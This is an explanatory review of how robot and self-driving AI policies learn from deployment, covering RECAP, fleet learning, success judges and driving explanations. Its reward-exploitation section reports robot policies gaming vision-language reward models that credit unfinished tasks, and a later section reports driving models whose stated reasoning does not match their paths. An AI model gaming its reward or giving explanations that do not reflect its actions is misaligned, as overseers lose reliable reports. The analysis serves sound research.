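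### Marking actions as better or worse than expected

A failed run may contain a perfect grasp, and a successful one may contain a fumble that cost ten seconds. Imitating everything would teach the robot its fumbles, while keeping only the successful runs would throw away the good grasps in the others. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, present a method called RECAP that keeps all the data and tells the policy which actions to prefer. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models, used it to turn π0.6 into π∗0.6. One round goes as follows:

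1. The robot performs the task with its current policy, and a person labels each run as a success or a failure.
2. In some of the runs, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong, as in HG-DAgger.
3. A second network, the value function, trains on all the runs so far. It learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until the task succeeds.
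4. Software compares the prediction at each moment with the prediction 50 steps later. If the robot made enough progress in between, the action gets the mark "positive", and otherwise "negative".
5. The policy trains on all the actions, with the mark as an extra piece of text in its input. When the robot works on its own afterwards, the input always contains the positive mark, so the policy produces the kind of action that went with it in training.

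The value function learns from a simple reward:

- 0 at the last step of a successful run
- −C at the last step of a failed run, where C is a large number
- −1 at every other step

Added up from any moment to the end of a successful run, these rewards give minus the number of steps still to go. A failed run gives a much lower total. The quantity behind the marks, called the advantage, is

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value 50 steps later − value now

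Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, so the value is −1,000. Fifty steps later, it predicts 900 more. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. If a sleeve had slipped and the new prediction were 1,100 steps, the advantage would be −50 − 1,100 + 1,000 = −150.

An action is marked positive only if its margin over the prediction exceeds a threshold, which the team usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own data qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, where demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy, the team raised the threshold so that only about 10% qualified, which favours the fastest work.

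RECAP skips this calculation for human corrections and marks them all as positive. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also write that taking over from a running robot is disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. A poor correction can therefore get the same mark in the training data as the robot's best work. The team uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leaves finer details, such as speed, to the robot's own runs, which probably limits the harm from poor corrections.

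### Laundry, espresso and boxes

The two-armed robot had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts, 500 to fold a button-up shirt, 200 to make a double espresso on a commercial machine, and 600 to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box. Amin and colleagues compared the final policy with π0.5, with π0.6, and with a version of π∗0.6 that had trained on demonstrations of the task but not on the robot's own runs. The last comparison is the most useful because it isolates the effect of training on those runs.

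That experience more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate on the button-up shirt and espresso tasks. Success was above 90% on every task except button-up shirts. Two established reinforcement-learning methods did much worse on the T-shirt task with the same data.

Throughput depends on both speed and success rate, so doubling it does not mean a robot is twice as reliable. If the failure rate for espresso halved to below 10%, the robot had already been succeeding about 80% of the time or more. At the same speed, going from 80% to 90% success raises completions per hour by only an eighth, so most of the doubling must have come from working faster.

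Corrections were not always necessary. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 runs each, with outcome labels but no interventions, raised throughput by 50%. Box assembly needed more data, with 600 autonomous runs and 360 runs with interventions in each round. Its throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

In another test, the team tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position where the earlier policy often made this mistake, and counted a run as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 runs, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues say it learned this without any intervention data, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so it is unclear whether the labels alone were enough.

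Which way a shirt's collar should face depends partly on what the user wants. The robot could learn the direction from the labels because a collar facing down changed the label. But it learned a fixed rule for one shirt, and the test never included a request for the collar to face down.

### Pooling the experience of a fleet

Expert interventions require an expert, which becomes expensive as the number of robots grows. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to do without these interventions in the last stage of training. The team, from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, first fine-tuned π0 on human demonstrations. Operators then supervised several robots at once and took over when necessary, and the team trained a shared policy on these interventions. In the final stage, the robots learned from their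 own successful runs, while people only labelled the outcomes and reset the scene.

The team tested each policy 120 times per task, 60 times on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The table gives the success rates in per cent. The last column shows how well six people did when operating the arms remotely.

| Task | Demonstrations | With interventions | With the fleet's own successes | Robots in final stage | Human operators |
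|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 16 | 90.8 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 16 | 82.5 |
| Charging a phone | 15.8 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 16 | 71.7 |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 32 | 83.3 |
| Packaging a phone | 1.7 | 79.2 | 98.3 | 96 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 36.3 | 81.0 | 97.3 | | 80.7 |

Interventions brought an average gain of 44.7 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for the final stage. But the final stage removed most of the remaining failures, and the policies ended up outperforming the operators on every task. The operators controlled robot arms, so this doesn't mean that the robots pack phones better than people do by hand.

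Individual operators differed widely. On phone packaging, the best two succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the worst in 5. If the people who correct robots vary this much, RECAP's rule that every correction is good looks doubtful. Yu and colleagues instead kept only interventions from successful runs and dropped the first moments of each takeover, when an operator may hesitate or move abruptly. They also ignored the samples in each training batch that the policy fitted worst, although they acknowledge that a poor fit does not prove the operator was wrong.

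### How failures choose which successes to practise

In the final stage, the policy never imitates a failed run. The failures instead determine which parts of the successful runs it practises most.

Suppose the lid topples off the phone box and the run ends. The software takes a clip of up to three seconds that stops about a third of a second before the end. It then looks through each stored successful run for the stretch that most resembles the clip, comparing the camera images and the positions of the joints and allowing the successful robot to have taken up to twice as long over the same movement. It keeps the ten closest matches, most of which should show a lid going on properly, and adds a second of movement before and after each one. Training then draws on these stretches more often, according to a priority that changes after each search:

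new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the sample that lies inside a matched stretch

A new sample starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies entirely inside a matched stretch, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while an unmatched sample's drops to 0.44, so training is about 3.3 times as likely to use the matched sample. If lids keep toppling, the priority of samples showing successful lid placement can approach 8.3, and it fades once the problem is solved.

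This selection was essential. With 16 robots on phone packaging, the full method reached 86.7%. Without the selection, the policy imitated all successful runs equally and fell from 79.2% to 64.2%, which shows that imitating its own successes can make a robot worse. The paper's theorem that imitating successes improves a policy covers only a single small update on fresh data, whereas real training makes thousands of updates on runs from older versions of the policy.

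### When experience made the robots worse

Small fleets often lost ground too. The table shows the result of the final stage on phone packaging, again starting from 79.2%.

| Robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

With two robots, phone charging fell from 60.0% to 40.0%, and with eight, stool assembly fell from 81.7% to 75.0%. Training on interventions from a single robot also cut stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7% and phone charging from 15.8% to 0.8%, although it improved flower arranging and folding. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, which did not carry over to the test robots.

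Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also supplied more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the policy needed many different robots or just many runs. The difference matters for a household with one robot, which could collect more runs over time but could not easily match the variety of 96 machines.

The method's results also depend on its settings. Besides turning off the selection, the team tried five other changes on phone packaging with 16 robots, and three of them left the policy worse than before the final stage. Leaving out the extra second before and after each match gave 57.5%, and sending updated policies to the robots five times as often gave 75.0%. A developer who copied the method without this tuning might well deploy a less reliable robot. Yu and colleagues' own version of RECAP also ended below the starting point on phone packaging,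 at 75.0%. However, it used only one round of training and a simpler value function, so it is weak evidence against the original.

### How reliable is 98.3%?

The final policy for phone packaging succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, clearly better than the 95 successes before the final stage. The 95% confidence interval is about 94.1% to 99.5% by the Wilson method, which the team uses for its error bars. On flowers, by contrast, the 50% reduction in failures that the paper reports was a drop from two failed trials to one.

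At a 98.3% success rate, a robot that did 50 such tasks a day would fail about 0.8 times a day. The ends of the interval correspond to about three failures a day and about one every four days. Some of these failures would be harmless, since the rules also count more than eight seconds without progress as a failure. But a household or factory would still need someone to deal with them.

A rarer failure takes far more trials to rule out. After 120 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or more if any trial failed.

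These calculations treat the trials as independent, but all 120 took place on two robots. One policy trained on interventions from eight robots charged the phone in 43 of 60 trials on the first test robot and 28 of 60 on the second, which was the same model. During a day of training with all 96 robots, some succeeded in most of their runs and others failed in most of theirs. The interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty about how a new robot would perform.

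A published score may not be repeatable. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the policy that won a 2025 simulated housework contest, using the official software and the published settings. On three of the 50 tasks, their scores differed from the posted ones by more than 27%. They suspect the cause was small random differences in how the simulator drew light, shadows and objects.

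Better policies also cannot prevent every breakdown. During the 96-robot day, Yu and colleagues recorded 30 faults in about 660 robot-hours, or about one every 22 robot-hours. Examples include a lost network connection, a computer that ran out of memory and an empty battery.

### Did the robots get better at understanding requests?

Each policy in the fleet study had only one instruction, such as "Pack the phone", so by Lian and colleagues' inequality this training could not teach it to respond differently to different requests. Amin and colleagues also specialised π∗0.6 for one task at a time. Neither study reports testing different requests in the same scene. The robots mainly improved at execution, such as placing a lid squarely or finishing a box before time ran out.

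When a robot gets better at carrying out actions, it can also act on its misunderstandings more often. Suppose a robot picks the right cup for 70% of requests and delivers whichever cup it picked 80% of the time. It brings the right cup for 56% of requests and the wrong one for 24%. If training with labels that don't distinguish between right and wrong cups raises the delivery rate to 98%, the robot brings the right cup for 69% of requests and the wrong one for 29%. A count of completed deliveries would show the improvement but not the increase in wrong cups.

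RECAP could in principle correct such errors. Its value function receives the instruction, so it could learn to rate reaching for the blue cup lower after a request for the red one than after a request for the blue one. To learn this, it would need data that includes both requests in the same kitchen, and the person labelling the runs would have to mark delivery of the wrong cup as a failure.

The fleet's method for choosing successes seems less suited to the job. Its search compares images and joint positions but not instructions, so after a robot wrongly took the blue cup, the closest matches would include successful runs in which someone had asked for the blue cup. The clip also covers only the last three seconds. If the mistake was noticed only when the robot delivered the cup, the robot would practise putting a cup down, which it had done correctly.

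Some evidence suggests that learning from outcomes can improve how a robot handles language. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy used the results of trial runs to learn which wording π0.5 would act on, but the runs took place during training, rather than deployment, and π0.5 did not change. To test whether deployment improves instruction-following, developers could collect labelled runs of several requests in each scene, retrain the policy, and measure its decision sensitivity before and after.

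### Unsafe runs that count as successes

A label can also leave out how the robot achieved a result. The contest that Rasouli and colleagues studied uses BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, and scores only the final state of the objects named in the task description. A robot can get full credit for putting a kettle in the cabinet even if it dropped the kettle first, and it loses no points for knocking a chopping board to the floor while slicing vegetables.

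Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the winning policy, which builds on π0.5. Failed grasps were the most common problem, but collisions were also frequent, almost always with furniture or objects the robot was not handling. In some runs the robot mixed up two tasks, for example by putting a shoe in the fridge. A score based only on the final state would count the misplaced shoe as an error but would miss the collisions.

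Rasouli and colleagues propose two stricter scores. The first gives no credit for an object that the robot dropped or left tilted by more than 30 degrees. In one example, the robot puts three appliances in a cabinet but leaves the door open, which earns 0.75 for three goals out of four. If it dropped one appliance on the way, the new score is 0.5. The second score adds goals for leaving other objects undisturbed, such as a chopping board. In their example, dropping the board lowers the result only from 0.67 to 0.63, and a robot that disturbed neither of the two extra objects would rise to 0.75 because the added goals also earn credit. The first score therefore penalizes rough handling more clearly. Neither score covers objects outside the task description.

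The trials on real robots had stricter rules than the contest. Spilling coffee, dropping a screw or moving a vase by more than two centimetres counted as a failure. Someone has to watch the whole run to apply these rules, because checking the final state isn't enough. If success were judged only by the final state, RECAP's reward could teach the robot to be careless. The reward subtracts 1 for every step, so a run that saves 100 steps by shoving a glass aside would score 100 more than a careful run if both counted as successes.

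### Automated judges

The 96 robots completed 9,834 runs in a single day, and people labelled the outcomes. Replacing those people with a model would save much work, but any wrong labels would go straight into training. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tries to measure how hard such errors are to find.

That study kept only simulated runs that the robot's own detector had marked as successes, then tried to separate the real successes from the false ones. Joint readings helped, but the differences in speed between them were around one part in a thousand. A real robot's sensors would not resolve differences that small as perfectly as the noise-free simulator did.

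Judging success from video is also difficult. *FailBench* (2026) collected 2,197 attempts at manipulation tasks from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots, to test how well models can tell from video whether an attempt succeeded. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. All five that could be compared directly with their base models scored lower, so fine-tuning had apparently made them worse at judging unfamiliar robots and tasks.

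The harm from a judge's errors depends on how good the policy already is. A judge might correctly label 95% of successful runs and 95% of failed ones. If a robot is new to a task and succeeds in 50 of 1,000 runs, the judge passes about 48 of the successes and about 48 of the 950 failures, so half of the runs the robot then imitates are failures. If the robot succeeds in 983 of 1,000 runs, the judge passes only about one failure, but it rejects about 49 successful runs along with 16 failed ones. Three quarters of the rejected runs are then successes, which would be a serious problem for a method that uses failures to decide what to practise.

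Errors matter during a task too. In the systems that *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) examines, a planner gives a VLA model one command at a time and moves on when a detector reports success. Deliberately corrupting 10% of the detector's decisions did not hurt performance. At higher rates, false reports of success hurt it drastically, probably because the planner moved on too early. Missed successes did less damage, but the experiment made each error independent of the last, so the next check usually corrected it. A real detector may be wrong many times in a row if its camera angle hides the object it needs to check.

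### Reward exploitation

When a model scores a robot's success, reinforcement learning can turn the model's accidental errors into systematic ones, because it favours any behaviour that earns a high score, even when that score is too high. In a simulated nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model often scored the task as complete before the nut was in place. The reward from the model rose during training, but the robot never learned to complete the task.

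*SOLE-R1* (2026) found the same pattern when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward. Training produced behaviour that looked like progress but did not solve the task. The models missed brief events, failed to identify objects in partial views, and gave credit when objects were merely close together or lined up. The paper's own model, trained specifically to supply rewards, more often failed in the opposite way. It usually did not score unfinished tasks as complete, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. This failure is safer because a robot that doesn't improve is easier to notice than one whose score keeps rising while the task remains unsolved.

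Training a robot to imitate only the runs that pass can still make false passes more common. Suppose 10% of a robot's runs leave the nut beside its peg in a way that the judge always mistakes for success. Half of the other runs succeed, and the judge grades all of those other runs correctly. If each new policy reproduces the mix of runs that passed, and the other runs still succeed half the time, false passes grow to 18% of all runs after one round, 31% after two and 64% after four.

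Some developers report better results with automated judges. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), the software first filters out runs that stray far from an expert's behaviour, and a vision-language model judges only the rest. These include pairs in which the robot moved almost identically but the object ended up in a different state. The paper reports that the model distinguished such runs accurately and that this improved the policy's learning. Filtering leaves fewer strange runs for the model to misjudge. However, a robot that moved just like the expert but brought the wrong cup would pass the filter, and the model would catch the mistake only if it compared the cup with the request.

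## How do self-driving cars revise their reading of the road?

A self-driving car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, so it has to revise its interpretation of the scene while moving, whereas a household robot can usually stop to do so.

Much of this revision concerns things the car has already seen. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead. From her last estimated position and speed, the tracking software predicts where she will be a tenth of a second later. It matches the prediction to a new detection, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

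new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

If the software predicts 20.0 metres, the sensor measures 20.6 and the gain is 0.3, the new estimate is 20.18 metres. The gain is lower when the sensor is noisy, for example in heavy rain. The software also keeps the cyclist's track while a parked van hides her. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind the van and the software assigns the cyclist's track to him, more position measurements will not correct the mistake.

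A single network may not keep such a list of objects. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's VLA model for driving, which plans the next six seconds from the last two seconds of camera images. A cyclist who disappeared behind a van three seconds ago is in none of those images, so the car loses track of her unless other software keeps a record of her.

### Reading another driver's response

A car cannot tell from a vehicle's position and speed whether the driver is about to give way, but it can estimate the probability with Bayes' rule, as the kitchen robot did with the two cups. Suppose the car is on a slip road, trying to join a busy lane just ahead of a lorry. It starts with a 50% probability that the lorry driver will give way. It signals, edges 30 centimetres towards the lane while leaving room to drop back, and observes the lorry for half a second.

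| Lorry's response | Probability if the driver is yielding | Probability if not | New estimate of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Keeps its speed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

If the lorry keeps its speed for another half second, the estimate falls to 0.10, and the car should look for a gap behind it instead. If the lorry slows down both times, the same arithmetic gives 0.98. That is too high, because a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking half a second later, whatever the reason.

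Edging forward makes the lorry's response informative. If the car had stayed where it was, even a willing driver would have had little reason to slow down. If the probability of slowing had been, say, 0.15 for a willing driver and 0.10 for an unwilling one, a lorry that kept its speed would have left the estimated probability that its driver was willing at 0.49.

The lorry may also slow down because the traffic in front of it is braking. The probability of slowing might then be 0.8 if the driver intends to yield and 0.6 if not, and the correct estimate that the driver intends to yield would be 0.57. A car that ignored the traffic ahead would still calculate 0.88 and might pull into a gap that was closing. The car can also partly change the intention it is trying to estimate, because edging forward can persuade a driver to yield when they had not meant to.

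### What recordings leave out

Most driving policies first learn by imitating recorded human driving. Recordings of competent drivers rarely show what a car would see after drifting half a metre towards the kerb, so the policy may not learn to correct small errors, which can then compound. Developers may also remove recorded mistakes. The people who labelled clips for Alpamayo-R1, for example, discarded illegal or unsafe driving. This is sensible if the model will imitate the clips, but it leaves even fewer examples of recovery.

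A policy can also learn to take the right action in response to the wrong cue. In the standard example, the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network can achieve a low error by braking when the light is on and ignoring the pedestrian ahead. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, and with the light off, the network doesn't brake.

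*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan and colleagues, identified this as a general problem and proposed a remedy. Their method separates the input into distinct features, trains a policy that can work with any assumption about which of them matter, and then runs the policy in the environment to find out which assumption is right. Just 20 features give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. De Haan and colleagues validated the method only in fairly simple, artificial settings.

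Covering the dashboard would hide the brake light, but other misleading cues are harder to remove. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concerns policies that copy the previous action. A driver's action nearly always resembles the one a tenth of a second earlier, so a policy that can infer its last action from recent images can score well by repeating it. After stopping at a red light, such a policy may stay stopped when the light turns green.

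Two later papers report behaviour of this sort. A version of Alpamayo-R1 trained only by imitation tended to stop partway through a junction and stay there, even when its stated reasoning called for it to accelerate. *PerlAD* (2026), which trains driving policies by reinforcement, reports that policies that had learned speed control only by imitation often collided or got stuck at the starting point. Copying is one possible explanation for both.

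### Scoring a path and scoring a drive

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, note that a causally confused policy can do well in open-loop tests and still perform poorly once it acts. An open-loop test gives the policy recorded images and compares its planned path with the one the human drove. The usual measure is the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between corresponding points on the two paths. If the human left one metre when passing a cyclist, a policy that leaves two metres is one metre off during the pass, while a policy that leaves only 20 centimetres is 0.8 metres off and gets the better score.

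In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan, works out what the cameras would see from the new position, and passes those images back to the policy. The policy therefore has to deal with situations it has created. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* adds that closed-loop results depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that follows the path, neither of which affects an open-loop score.

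Codevilla and colleagues found in 2018 that two driving models with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. In 2025, Alpamayo-R1's developers called this gap between prediction error and driving performance well established, citing a 2023 study by Dauner and colleagues. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) measured it again by comparing eight newer methods' scores on NAVSIM, which evaluates planned paths on recorded scenes, with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation.

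The correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). With so few methods, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship. NAVSIM's composite score, which includes collisions, staying on the road and progress, correlated much more strongly with the driving score, at 0.90, though some methods ranked differently on the two scores. Progress was the best single predictor, at 0.83. The collision measure reached only 0.45, because its scores were bunched near the maximum.

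*DriveE2E* (2025) compared successive versions of one model, UniAD, during training. Displacement error again followed a different trend from closed-loop success, while the open-loop collision rate followed the same trend but fluctuated much more. A collision measure may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of an imperfect model than for ranking several good ones.

A closed-loop simulation isn't necessarily interactive. In the tests reported in *Lao Siji* (2026), an entry in a driving challenge that uses NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the merging car pulled in ahead of the lorry, the simulator might report a collision that a real driver would have prevented by braking.

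The challenge gives zero for an at-fault collision, for leaving the road, or for straying four metres or more from the route. Otherwise,

score = min(p / 0.8, 1)

where p is the car's progress relative to the recorded drive. A car that gets 60% as far scores 0.75, and one that gets 80% as far receives full marks, which leaves some room for caution. Alpamayo-R1's developers instead excluded events in which the car was more than four metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images become less reliable there. That exclusion could hide some of a policy's worst departures.

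### Learning from simulated driving

Closed-loop reinforcement learning trains a policy on the consequences of its own actions, which recorded drives don't contain. The policy in *AXE* (2026) first learns from recorded drives to choose among 8,192 candidate paths, then trains in the AlpaSim simulator. To save computation, it makes two decisions a second in simulation instead of ten. Colliding or leaving the road brings a penalty and ends the run immediately.

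*RAD-2* (2026) reports some of the clearest gains. Its system combines a network that generates paths with one that scores them, and is trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. In safety-oriented scenarios, the system's collision rate was 0.234, compared with 0.533 for an earlier model, ResAD. Its at-fault collision rate was 0.092, compared with 0.264 for ResAD. These rates come from selected scenarios, so they do not indicate how often either model would crash on the road. Because the comparison is between two different systems, it also does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

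*PerlAD* comes closer to testing the value of interaction. In its training simulation, a model predicts how the surrounding traffic would react to the car, and the policy performed better as the share of reactive scenarios increased. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also trains its driving policy inside a learned model of the world and reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios. However, a policy trained this way can only be as realistic as the predicted reactions. If the simulated drivers yield too readily, the policy will learn to merge too aggressively.

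### Does the car do what its reasoning describes?

Before it plans a path, Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation, which its developers call a chain of causation. For example, it might write that the car is slowing down for a pedestrian. If the path depended on this text, the explanation could help engineers tell whether a mistake came from the car's interpretation or its planning.

The developers trained this agreement directly. For each scene, the model generates several pairs of text and path, and training makes the pairs with above-average rewards more likely. To measure agreement, software converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software cannot interpret the text.

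A separate model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. The table shows the results as the developers added rewards to a small version of the model.

| Training | Path error (m) | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| With reward for reasoning | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| With rewards for reasoning and agreement | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
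| With rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the explanations, but they matched the planned path less often. The agreement reward corrected this and made the paths more accurate, but close encounters became slightly more common. They fell substantially only with the safety reward. These results come from planned paths in recorded scenes, so the reinforcement learning was not closed-loop.

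The developers also tested in AlpaSim whether learning to explain decisions improves driving. In 75 difficult scenes, a model trained with explanations left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for one trained only on paths. They also claim a 25% reduction in close encounters, but the rate fell only from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene and well within the margins of error.

NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 1.5 and the larger Alpamayo 2 Super. In a developer post, it reports an open-loop error of 0.911 metres for Alpamayo 2 Super and 0.916 metres for a version of Alpamayo 1.5. Their AlpaSim scores, the average number of kilometres between incidents, were 1.50 ± 0.13 and 1.37 ± 0.10. The newer model seems slightly better in closed loop, but the ranges overlap.

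### Agreement without dependence

The agreement reward measures only whether the text matches the path, not whether either suits the road. A car that accelerated towards a red light while its text said "accelerate" would receive the full reward for agreement, though the other rewards should penalise it. The text and path can also match because both depend on the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that in some designs the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

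Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by editing a model's explanation while keeping the images the same. They measured how much further the path moved after the edit than after a harmless paraphrase. They also checked whether, without the edit, the path ended up on the side the text stated. These are their results for three models on the same recorded drives.

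| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing its meaning | Path went in the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 67 cm | 4 to 26 cm | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 22 cm | 7 to 48 cm | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | under 1 cm | 48 to 64 cm | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text described its direction most accurately, yet changing the meaning of that text had little effect on its path. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most strongly to changes in meaning, but its stated direction was no more accurate than chance. How well a model's text matches its path evidently doesn't show how much the path depends on the text. Blanking the cameras moved the models' paths by 2.6 to 3.3 metres, so the images affected the paths far more than the text did.

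According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version of Alpamayo-R1 learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have made the path more sensitive to the text, but it did not improve the match in direction between the two. The test of direction may be too strict, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started.

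*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) avoided this problem by having people judge 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. A third of the explanations were unreliable, usually because they cited something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was in the next lane. Of the explanations involving lane changes, 16 of 42 were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 for lane keeping. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these proportions may differ in ordinary driving.

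Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, and Yu, Feng and Elbaum built software to detect mismatches while the car is driving. The software performed better when it received the path relative to the lanes, but it still raised many false alarms. It also cannot detect an error when the car misreads the road and follows a path that matches the misreading.

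Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested understanding more directly by asking models which objects affect the car and what would happen if those objects changed. Across 13 models, answer accuracy was almost unrelated to path accuracy (r = −0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model they paired it with, answered 70.6% correctly. They attribute such losses largely to rewards that tie reasoning to familiar paths. However, they counted as wrong any answer their software could not parse, so part of the gap may reflect Alpamayo's greater difficulty with the required format.

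There is also evidence that the text sometimes matters. VLADriveBench, a study described by Yu, Feng and Elbaum, found in simulation that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions. When Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that a model had cited, the model's new explanation no longer mentioned it, so the text was at least responding to the scene. But the model's new path did not always follow the new explanation. A high agreement score is therefore good evidence that the text and motion match, but weak evidence that the model has understood the road.

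### Help from a distance

When a driverless car cannot resolve a situation, it can request remote assistance. Waymo's remote assistants see the car's camera feeds and other sensor data. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the car then compares their guidance with its own assessment, and it can request clarification or reject the guidance and stay where it is safe.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, or roughly one hour of staff time for every 340 miles. These figures don't measure how often the cars need help. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special team based in the United States can move a stopped car.

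Other companies allow more direct control. Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving, and techyes (2026) reports that Tesla staff have occasionally driven cars remotely at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car moves 90 centimetres before a command delayed by 200 milliseconds takes effect. When remote staff only advise the car, its own software still handles immediate hazards, so a short delay matters less.

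Remote assistance can correct an interpretation error only if the car recognises that it needs help or someone else notices the problem. The assistant can also be wrong. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office writes that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the car and its remote assistant should therefore be judged together. That seems right, since a car that always follows its assistant's advice will also follow dangerous advice.

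### Requests from passengers

A passenger who says "I'm not in a hurry" is commenting on how the car drives, not on what is in the road. *LLM4AD* (2024) describes the Talk2Drive field trials, in which a language model converted remarks like this into settings, such as a target speed, for existing driving software. That software still followed the path and controlled the car.

With the system, human drivers took over 56.3% to 100% less often, depending on the scenario. This suggests that the car's driving style suited them better, not that the car understood traffic better. In some trials, held in a car park, the car followed a fixed path and changed only its speed.

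*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) ran Talk2Drive's software with several language models to look for safety problems. The software transcribes speech, passes it to a language model and converts the reply into a command for the vehicle. Even under ideal test conditions, the study found failures related to delay and to the values reflected in the models' decisions. The study was designed to show that such failures exist, not how often they occur. Fixed limits on speed and following distance would contain some of these failures, because a passenger's "hurry up" could then change the driving only within those limits.

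Alpamayo 2 Super's network receives route instructions as language, alongside the camera images. This gives the instructions more influence than a speed setting, but it also means the network can ignore them, as VLA models for robots often do. NVIDIA's software includes an optional setting that strengthens their effect, using the same principle as Fang and colleagues' guidance for robot arms. The setting requires two processors with at least 70 gigabytes of memory each, so it is currently more practical for simulation than for a car.

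### From a road event to a training example

To improve the next version of a policy, developers have to turn recorded events into examples. *Alpamayo-R1* describes how NVIDIA does this:

1. Software searches the recordings for particular kinds of event, such as another vehicle cutting in, and balances the number of each.
2. It marks a moment about half a second before the car begins to respond.
3. A person or a vision-language model looks for possible causes in the two seconds before that moment, then uses the following six seconds to determine what the driver decided.
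4. The person or model writes an explanation that connects the decision to its cause.

NVIDIA also reconstructs recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes in AlpaSim, where a new driving policy can respond differently from the recording. The explanations in NVIDIA's training data are inferred, because nobody asked the drivers why they acted. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) notes that the same movement can have different causes. If a driver slowed down for a junction just as a pedestrian came into view, the label could name the pedestrian and teach the model the wrong reason for braking.

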